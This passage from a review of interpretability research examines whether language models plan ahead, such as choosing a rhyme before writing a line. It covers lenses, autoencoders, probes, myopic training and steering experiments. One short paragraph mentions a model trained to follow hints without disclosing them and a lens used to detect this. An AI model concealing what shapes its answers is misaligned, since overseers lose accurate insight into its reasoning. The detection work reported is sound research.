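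A transcoder is a related dictionary that learns to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward network (MLP) from that network's input. Each feature therefore has one direction that activates it and another that it writes. One feature responded to the concept of water in several languages together with common French words, and it wrote "eau", the French word for water.

In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Lindsey and colleagues used for their rhyme experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output $\hat y$ at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of all layers up to that point:

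$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell} f_k$$

One feature can then represent a concept that would otherwise need a separate copy in every layer. This makes it easier to trace how a candidate word affects the output, but the tracing is done in the imitation, so the result needs checking in the original model.

Natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, produce sentences. One trained model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a text $z$, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

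$$z = \text{Verbalizer}(h),\qquad \hat h = \text{Reconstructor}(z)$$

The closer $\hat h$ is to $h$, the more information about the activation the text must have carried. A sentence can express relations that a list of single words can't, such as who is doing what to whom. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that because the two models train together, the verbalizer can learn to add claims with no basis in the activation, which the reconstructor learns to use as a kind of code.

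The tools sometimes disagree. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to the natural language autoencoder's description, the model represented the user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens, applied at a single layer, showed no words specific to Russian at those positions. Either the description was wrong or the lens failed to detect something, and we can't tell which from the readouts alone.

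### Misses, false positives and replications

The most obvious limit of the Jacobian lens is that it reads out only single tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Researchers could easily miss a rhyme word of two or three tokens, or mistake it for another word that starts the same way.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two remedies. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. They then compared the average activation at the end of each word's passages with the average for other words to get a direction for the whole word. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer. For the oracle lens, they trained a model to propose short phrases that together account for an activation.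 At most positions the phrases looked like upcoming text, but at full stops and line breaks they often read like comments on the situation. This matters to anyone looking for rhyme words at a line break.

A second doubt is that the readouts favour common words. An informal test on two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-2 small and medium, found that a constant in the final output step favours frequent tokens, with a correlation of 0.66 between this constant and log word frequency. Both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens include that step, so both favour words like "the". This can distort comparisons between them. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$, the Jacobian lens appeared to beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas.

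Frequency can't explain the main results on Claude. One experiment instructed the models to concentrate on something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. "Orange" then ranked first in the lens readout in several layers. Without the instruction, the target words almost never ranked first, although they were just as frequent in the language. But merely mentioning the target in the prompt put it first on most trials, nearly as often as an instruction to focus on it did. An echo of the prompt is therefore a much more serious concern than word frequency, at least in these models.

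The same GPT-2 test found that the full Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. The Jacobian lens isn't designed for this task, and Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of the three lenses at it. Its failure to predict tokens one to five places further on is stronger evidence against it, because it is supposed to register later words. Still, the tester checked whether the lenses could predict a particular text, not whether either could find unspoken intermediate words.

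The test used only 60 prompts, two models with at most 355 million parameters, and a lens fitted to 30 texts. The small number of texts probably doesn't explain the result, since using 150 changed little and 10 were enough on Sonnet 4.5 to beat the other lenses. More likely, GPT-2 is an unusual case, because the logit lens works exceptionally well on it. Either way, researchers can't assume that the Jacobian lens will work on a model just because it works on Claude.

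Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried it on a much larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to 25 texts. Swaps in the category-naming experiment had a weak but positive effect. Tests with prompts in several languages and with misspelled words replicated. In two-step factual questions, the intermediate swaps worked at first sight, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. For a pair such as France and Paris, the direction for the country may simply contain some of the direction for its capital, so a successful swap of the intermediate word would not prove that the model had used it as a step. (In the Claude models, swaps of the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation there.)

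The poetry and arithmetic tests failed on Qwen. Nanda thinks a mistake by the team or the model's weaker abilities could be responsible, and still considers the paper's core claims replicated. That may be fair for the claim that models keep intermediate results in a form the lens can read. But poetry is the most important test of planning, and the lens evidence for planning in poetry still comes only from Anthropic's models.

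At the line breaks of poems, the Qwen lens instead showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence", followed in later layers by "song" or "poem". These tokens also appeared on puns, crossword clues and even gibberish. Steering against them made the model less likely to continue a poem in rhyme or to recognize a pun. This result is preliminary, because steering at any single position did nothing and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. If it holds up, some words in a readout describe what the model is doing with a text and are not candidates for its output.

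Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested both predictions on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had learned to follow hints without mentioning them. The lens produced almost no false positives on texts without hints. On texts with hints, its detection score was 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple count of the words in the transcript. This difference was smaller than the minimum the commenter had set in advance for a real advantage.

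## Does it show planning if later text can be predicted from early activations?

Since 2023, researchers have used activations to predict a model's next few tokens, the length of its answer and the topic of its next paragraph before the model writes them. Some take this as evidence of planning. For example, *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, infers that a model has formed an overall strategy and settled on a length if a probe at the first generated token predicts how long the response will be. But if the prompt asks for 200 words, a reader could predict the length from the prompt alone.

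The problem is a general one, because a model calculates each activation from the text up to that point and from nothing else. Let $x$ be that text, $h = f(x)$ the activation and $Y$ some property of the later text, such as its length. Then

$$I(h;Y) \le I(x;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. No probe, however good, can learn more about the later text from the activation than a perfect reader could learn from the words.

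This limit isn't much use as a baseline, though, because a perfect reader could run a copy of the model. A fairer comparison is with a reader who sees the prompt but not the activations, such as a person or a different program. If this reader predicts the length of the answer as well as the probe does, the probe may only have picked up a property of the question. If the probe does much better, the activation probably contains information about what this particular model will do. Most decoding studies use weaker baselines, such as random guessing, so we have to estimate how well this reader would have done.

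### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tested whether the activation at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New".

The researchers used linear models to predict a later token directly from the activation. They also transplanted the activation into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model would then write "New York". The most accurate method was a transplant in which ten trained vectors replaced the words of the unrelated prompt. It predicted the token after the next one more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which relies on how often pairs of tokens occur together.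 Accuracy for this token was highest in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it was highest in the last layer.

The method also worked on text other than famous names. Its accuracy was slightly lower for names that span several tokens, at 44%, 42% and 37% for one, two and three tokens beyond the next.

A reader might also be able to predict the later text. For example, anyone who knows Madison Square Garden could complete the sentence about it. A bigram baseline can't, because it ignores nearly all of the context, while GPT-J's activation could draw on an average of 535 earlier tokens. The team also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The method was right 95% of the time when the model was more than 90% confident about its next token, but only 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%.

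The best method had another advantage because, according to the paper's formulas, the transplanted run also received the correct tokens in between. When recovering "York", it already had "New", so the activation only had to supply enough context to favour "York" over "Jersey" or "Zealand". The linear models, which had only the activation, mostly scored between 20% and 30%, depending on the type of token.

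At longer distances, the exact words of ordinary text are much harder to decode. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on passages that three models had written as continuations of general text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. They had only 1,000 training passages, so better probes might do better than the baseline. Still, probes with the same number of training examples did far better on rhyming couplets at about the same distance, which suggests that the result depends on the text as well as the probe. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a similar limit for sequences from an artificial grammar with 32 tokens, where probes clearly beat chance only for the next token.

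### Properties of a whole answer

The length or conclusion of an answer may be predictable even if its wording isn't. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested this on eight open models with seven or eight billion parameters, four of them base models and four tuned to follow instructions. They took activations at the end of the prompt, before the first output token, and trained small neural networks as probes for six properties:

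- the number of tokens in the answer,
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem,
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story,
- the option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning,
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct, which the paper calls "answer confidence", and
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

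For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85, but it fell to 0.64 when the probe was trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another. For the number of reasoning steps, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66. On the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing both within and across collections.

These correlations are strong, but the prompts contain many clues about the responses. One prompt is a question about why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, which invites a long answer. In a maths problem, Randy has 60 mango trees and five fewer than half as many coconut trees, and a reader can roughly count the steps needed to find the total. In a multiple-choice question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". A reader can guess which option the model will choose without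 seeing its activations. Even the probe for correct answers may be detecting how difficult a question is.

The animal task is the most interesting of the six because the prompt leaves the choice open. After an opening sentence about a car named Dependable, the model introduced a parrot, which few readers would have guessed. But the probe chose among only four classes, and a story's setting can make some animals more likely. Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment suggests that models hardly depend on the copy of this information at the end of the prompt.

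Dong and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could predict "oui" or "non" just by detecting that the first token will be French. They therefore required that the property not follow from the next token, for example by asking the model to explain its reasoning before choosing an option. This prevents a probe from predicting the answer from the first word of the response, such as "He" in an explanation of Sammy's choice, but the probe could still predict it from the question.

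They also argue that simple correlations can't explain the results, since the information builds up over the layers and isn't in the initial embeddings. But the last token of a chat prompt is usually the same formatting marker, so any information about the question has to reach it through attention. A probe for the question's difficulty would therefore show the same build-up. A probe's transfer between collections of prompts is similarly weak evidence of planning, because open-ended questions tend to get long answers in any collection.

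In another experiment, the team asked models to predict the length of their answers or the animal in their stories. The models did much worse than the probes. The paper concludes that models encode more planning information than they can explicitly access. This may be right, but the length probe had an advantage because it was trained on many examples of the model's answer lengths, while the model was given at most a few examples.

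A better control would be to train an equally powerful predictor on the text of the prompts, or on the activations of a different model that reads them. If the original probe still predicted better, it would be using information specific to the model that writes the answer. Even then, the result wouldn't show that the model itself uses this information. Dong and colleagues leave that question to future work.

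### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) count a model as planning at a given scale, such as the paragraph, if researchers can decode information about content at that scale before the model writes it. This definition is easy to test and doesn't assume any particular mechanism, but it would count the idle version of the couplet as planning, even though the "away" present at the line break affects nothing.

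The team studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at paragraph breaks, using two methods. In the first, they copied the activations at a break into a prompt containing only a start marker and another paragraph break, then let the model continue writing. This method involves no training, so it can't have learned to guess from correlations. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, and a separate program turned that summary back into text.

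They scored each text by comparing it with the paragraph the model had actually written. They measured the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the two texts, which is 1 when the summaries point in exactly the same direction. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the texts had related subjects and shared details with some supporting facts. They gave the model an empty prompt or the first few tokens of the real paragraph as baselines, and the whole preceding text as an upper reference.

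| What the method had to work with | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| First 5 tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First 10 tokens of the paragraph | – | 51% | – |
| Copied activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map from activations | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

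Pochinkov and colleagues describe the decoded information as comparable to seeing about five tokens of the next paragraph. The first five tokens of a paragraph are often enough to identify its topic, and the linear map was good at recovering topics but almost never recovered substantial details. The comparison does not mean that the map recovered the next five words.

The last row is the closest these experiments come to testing a reader of the text. The reader was the same model, so it wasn't independent, but with the whole text to draw on it came much closer to the real paragraph than either decoding method did. An independent reader who saw the prompts would also rarely have been wrong about the general subject, because the prompts specified the type of text and gave its title, topics and approximate length.

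This matters even more for the team's attempt to decode an outline of the whole text from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases and shared even minimal details in only 24%. The prompt already contained the title and topics, so these matches are weak evidence of a plan. The team also calls the results at this scale relatively weak, and suggests that the small model either doesn't plan whole texts or doesn't store the plan in a form that a linear map can decode.

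An experiment on Gemma 2 9B measured when the next paragraph's topic can be decoded from activations. The team chose pairs of topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture, and copied activations from individual tokens around the paragraph break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So a topic may be settled in advance and still not appear in the readout until the model is about to write about it. The model may store a plan elsewhere or spread it over many tokens, in which case copying activations from a single token would miss it. But these results look more like last-moment preparation than a plan for the second paragraph held throughout the first.

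### Training without an incentive to prepare

At a paragraph break, the topic of the next paragraph also helps to predict its first word. Training could therefore lead a model to compute the topic there, as a breadcrumb, even if it never rewarded pre-caching.

The myopic training that Wu and colleagues devised removes the incentive to pre-cache. To see how, imagine that the model has a separate copy of its weights for each position. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ the loss at position $j$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

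$$\sum_i\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big)$$

where $\nabla_{\theta_i}$ shows how a small change in the weights at position $i$ would change a loss. The term with $\ell_i$ improves the computation at a position for the sake of its own next token. The terms with $j>i$ improve it for the sake of later tokens, and myopic training deletes them. Later positions can still read earlier activations through attention and can learn to read them better.

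The team's artificial task shows what happens when preparation is essential. At each position, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1, and must produce

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. A model with two layers can solve this if its first layer computes the sine of each number as it arrives and its second layer adds up the stored values. If nothing is stored, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder. The sine of a number never helps with the answer at that number's own position.

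In one version, the switch was on only 1% of the time, so a stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being used. The ordinary model computed the sines anyway. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a trivial model that always answers zero. When the switch was always on, the ordinary model's loss was 0.0074 and the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than the trivial model's.

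Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to prepare information it will seldom need. But the model had no other good option in this task, because random numbers carry no information about one another. In natural text, information that helps to predict the next word often helps with later words too.

This is probably why myopic training hurt GPT-2's performance so little. The gap of 0.12 in loss means that the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability, as a geometric average. The myopic model did better at the beginning of a text, because it could use all its capacity to predict the next token. It fell behind as the text grew longer and an ordinary model could have prepared more in advance.

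The most direct evidence that larger models pre-cache more comes from a different procedure. Ten million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so the researchers took already trained Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained them further in either the ordinary or the myopic way. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two versions grew with model size. But the models had already learned under ordinary training, so the myopic versions had to readjust. The largest model also had the lowest learning rate, so part of its gap may come from unfinished readjustment. The sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't measure preparation over longer distances.

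### Where individual features come from

The gap between ordinary and myopic models is a single number for a whole model. Rofin and colleagues developed a way to trace individual features to the training signals that produced them. For an activation at a given layer and position, they divide the total signal into three parts:

- the direct signal, which runs from the loss on the immediate next token back through this activation,
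- the pre-cached signal, which runs back through it from the losses on later tokens, and
- the shared signal, which bypasses the activation but still affects it, because all positions use the same weights.

Together these parts make up the whole signal. To apply the method, the researchers train a model and use a probe to find the direction of a feature. Then they train the model again from the same random start, with the same data in the same order, and measure at every step how far each part of the signal moves the feature towards its final form.

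One experiment tested this on a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, the colour of some pieces doesn't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could still recover the colour of these pieces, though less accurately than that of the others. As expected, the direct signal made no detectable contribution to this information. The pre-cached signal made a small one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on the paper's scale, and the shared signal seems to have made a larger one, with an interval of 2.93 to 9.91. Much of the information was therefore present because the model needed the same computation at other positions. The result comes from a single training run, but it shows that a probe can find information with no immediate use even when later tokens provided little of the incentive to compute it.

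In a small language model trained on children's stories, features for parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct signal. Pre-caching mattered more for features that track a token's position in the whole story, at least in the middle layers. So even a tiny model seems to prepare some information about a text's larger structure.

Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers instead switched off one feature at a time, at a token where it was especially active, and measured how the model's predictions for the following tokens changed. They summarised the result as a ratio:

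$$Q=\frac{\text{total change in the predictions after the next token}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}$$

A high $Q$ means that a feature's effects are mostly delayed, which suggests pre-caching, and a low $Q$ means that they are mostly immediate. A feature for the article "An" had a $Q$ of 0.011, while a feature for class and method definitions in code had a $Q$ of almost 14,000. Features related to code and formal structure were common at both extremes. The ratio describes the finished model, so it is only indirect evidence of how training produced a feature.

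The team then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which feature directions these maps relied on most. Reliance on a feature correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so features with mostly immediate effects contributed more. The team based its conclusion in favour of breadcrumbs on this result.

This result is good evidence about what decoders detect in ordinary text, and the late appearance of paragraph topics fits it well. But it is weaker evidence against planning than it looks, because a feature involved in planning could still count as direct. For example, the "accountant" feature that makes a model write "an" could have a low $Q$, because switching it off would greatly change the next prediction.

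The researchers also compare predictions for the same passage with and without the feature, instead of letting the model write a new continuation. $Q$ therefore leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing the words in between, which is how a planned word would guide a line. The linear maps can also miss some effects, because they only detect information that already points to a particular token. A feature for class definitions could influence many later lines of code without making any one later token easy to decode.

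### Breadcrumbs that the model uses later

A successful readout shows that a certain position contains information about later text in a form the tool can extract. The experiment with paragraph topics shows that this isn't trivial. Readouts can also be useful in practice, and Dong and colleagues suggest that an operator could use them to predict the length of an answer and allocate computing power accordingly. This would work even if the probe had only learned to recognise questions that get long answers. For research on planning, a readout mainly indicates where an intervention might be worth trying.

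Evidence for breadcrumbs doesn't settle whether the model uses the information later. The terms "breadcrumb" and "pre-caching" describe why a model computes something, and a model can make heavy use of information it first computed for another purpose. Training didn't reward the myopic version of GPT-2 for preparing information for later positions, but the model still benefited greatly from context. Some of this benefit came from the preceding words themselves, but later positions could also use whatever earlier positions had computed for their own predictions.

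Suppose a model reaches a paragraph break and represents "Mayan architecture" because this helps it choose the first word. Twenty tokens later, attention can retrieve the same representation and help keep the paragraph on its subject. The representation would have started as a breadcrumb but would still guide the text. Alternatively, the later tokens may get the topic directly from the prompt and not use the copy at the break. A probe would succeed in both cases, and so would a transplant into an empty prompt, because the copied activation is the only source of the topic there. To find out which source the model relies on, researchers have to change the activation at the break, leave the original prompt in place, and see what the model writes.

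## Do models choose a rhyme before they write the line?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on a rhyme. A model could choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it first and write the line to fit. The finished couplet may be the same either way, so researchers keep the first line in the prompt, change an activation at one point, and check whether the model writes a different ending and different words before it.

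### The rabbit couplet

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise its rhymes. They traced "rabbit" back through the model with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an output and how they affected one another. Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model had written "His".

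An attribution graph describes a trained imitation of the model, so the team checked it on the model itself. They intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress at the other tokens. However, the team also added "green" at those tokens, and it had no effect.

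The candidate word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This made the model more likely to write "like a", which "rabbit" could then follow. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. The stricter definitions of planning require this kind of effect on the whole line. The suppression also shows that the model relied on a candidate it had produced itself, which adding a word the model hadn't produced can't show.

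In a broader test, the team added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the added word overrode the rhyme. The model still built a sensible line around that word. One line the paper presents as a success for "rabbit" ends in "like a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

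The 70% figure measures how often the model carries out a plan that researchers have inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary may not have captured the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

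### Two newer Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the first line, "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The Jacobian lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the "fight" and "light" directions in the model's activations, the line's ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light".

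The change from "fight" to "light" is weak evidence of planning by itself. Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, including the last one before the rhyme. Lens directions promote particular words by construction, so adding "light" just before the final word could produce "light" at the end of almost any line. The word "morning" is stronger evidence because the model wrote it before "light", although the researchers had not added it. It leads into "light" much as "coming" leads into "fight", so the internal word affected a word choice earlier in the line.

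Even so, "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the "light" direction might make "morning" more likely through association alone, even in prose. Making the same swap in an unrhymed sentence would help check this. Because the researchers intervened at all positions, the experiment also doesn't show where the model stored the rhyme.

A larger test in the same paper gives similar but less specific evidence. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote far worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5. But it also became much worse at summarising and translating, so the damage may have had little to do with rhyme.

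Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went back to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit again and again, and "habit" as well. The team rewrote it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and the carrot became cheese. They turned both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference between them:

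$$h' = h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat h_{\text{mouse}}-\hat h_{\text{rabbit}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{mouse}}-\hat h_{\text{rabbit}}\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation at the line break, the two $\hat h$ terms are the reconstructed activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change relative to the size of $h$. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" were then the most common endings and appeared about equally often. One such line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

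Unlike the swap in Sonnet 4.5, this intervention changed only the line break, so it supports Lindsey and colleagues' finding about where the plan is located. The intervention is weaker evidence that the rhyme guides the rest of the line. It replaced "starving" with "ferocious", which doesn't lead to "mouse" any better. The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be only partly captured by the translation into words.

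The choice of couplet is also a problem because it had been public since 2025, and Opus 4.6 may have been trained on it. If so, "rabbit" could appear at the line break partly because the model had memorized a famous example.

### Steering towards a new rhyme in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Claude, so they study models whose weights are public. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of them, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They compared average activations instead of training a dictionary of features.

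They used ten groups of rhyming words, with 85 first lines for each group. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they took the average activation at the end of lines in "-ight", subtracted the average for lines in "-ing", and multiplied the result by 1.5:

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

They then added $s$ to the activation at a single token of a new first line, either its last word (the first rhyme word) or the line break after it. For each steering direction, they sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines, which gave 1,000 couplets.

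Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", although "wing" was still in the prompt. In most models, steering at the first rhyme word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one. The clear exceptions were the untuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

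To check whether steering had changed more than the ending, the team used its completion test, in which a model supplies the missing last word of a second line without seeing the first line. In all 23 models, completions of ordinary lines matched the original rhyme more often than chance. Completions of lines written under steering matched the new rhyme nearly as often. This makes it unlikely that the rhyme has no effect on a line until its end.

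This result could also come from shared subject matter, because some rhyming words, such as "night", "light" and "bright", are related in meaning. Steering towards "-ight" might make the model write about light, and a line about light may well end in "light" regardless of the rhyme. Averaging over 85 lines would weaken this effect but might not remove it. Maar and colleagues also chose the layer and position where steering worked best, so their figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical effect.

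Steering Gemma 2 9B towards a different rhyme can change words earlier in the line. The first line of one couplet ended in "reddish brick", and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continued with "every trick", but when steered towards rhymes in "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain". Steering had therefore changed the word after "enduring" from "every" to "sun", before the model reached the rhyme.

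The researchers then removed the steering and set only the outputs of two attention heads to their values from the steered run. In this couplet, that restored 89% of the shift from "every" towards "sun". Across four couplets, the share restored ranged from 59% to 93%. Both heads read from the first rhyme word and the line break at every token of the second line, but they had a large effect only at certain points, mostly towards the end. In this model, then, information about the rhyme is available throughout the second line, and the model uses it before the last word.

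### Where the rhyme information sits

Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the first rhyme word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui examined this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first token after it. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller Qwen and Llama models showed no clear gap. So in large models, the line break is one of the places where information about the rhyme is easiest to read.

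To test whether the models used it, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. The other pairs used "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". The words in each pair are close in meaning but differ in sound, so a change of subject is a much less likely explanation for the results than in the steering experiments. Each prompt supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". After Ma and Rui patched activations from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt, one model finished the line with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

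The table gives the share of lines that took on the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one position. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

| Model | Patch at the first rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 85% | 67% |

Every model in the table used information from the first rhyme word, but only the largest Gemma 3 model relied on the copy of it at the line break. As a control, Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the first rhyme word with zeros or with an activation from a sentence about the weather. Hardly any lines then took on the new rhyme, so simply disturbing the model was not enough to produce it.

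Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time showed that control of the rhyme shifts from the first rhyme word to the line break. Patching the first rhyme word was very effective in the early layers. Around layer 30, its effect dropped sharply and the effect of patching the line break rose, peaking at 63% in layer 33. That estimate comes from five pairs of prompts, with individual rates from 40% to 90% and a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also checked the result with steering, which produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40. The shift therefore seems well supported, though its exact strength is less certain.

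Most of the effect passes through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them directed at least 95% of their attention from the line break to the first rhyme word. To isolate this route, Ma and Rui replaced only the activation at "fright" in the "fright" prompt, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads and heads that attended to the comma had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because there were so few prompt pairs, and its confidence interval extends beyond 100%.

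It is less clear what information the heads copy from "fright" to the line break. It could be just the sound "-ight", without any choice between "night", "light" and "sight". Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their patching results don't show whether the model had stored a sound or chosen a word. Lindsey and colleagues, however, found features for the individual candidate words in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

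### The last token before the rhyme

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the Claude position test on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for committing early to an outcome and not correcting it later. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given only one line, so the prompts contained an example couplet, a third line, and a fourth line missing only its last word.

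One prompt ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around", one token at a time. Doing this at nearly every token left the probability of "around" near its normal value of about 1 in 20 million, but doing it at the last token of the prompt raised the probability to 46%. In Llama, the same method raised the probability of a different added word to 78%.

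The first version, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. Jacopin corrected the claim in July. The small models matched Claude only in having a single position where the intervention changed the rhyme. In Claude, that position was the line break, several words before the rhyme. In the small models, it was the token immediately before the missing word, and the same intervention at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

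The correction matters because by the last token the model has only the next word left to choose, and a feature that promotes "around" can influence that choice directly. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up from September, included random features as a control. All ten random features in Gemma, and nine of ten in Llama, had their greatest effect on their own favoured words at the last token. Their effects were far weaker than the rhyme feature's, and in Gemma they never raised a word's probability above 4 in a million. The size of the jump was therefore specific to the rhyme feature, but random features also had their greatest effect at the last token because a change there has the shortest route to the next word.

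Jacopin found that the suppressed rhyme features were already inactive at the last token, so the intervention pushed the activation in another artificial direction rather than removing a plan that the model was using.

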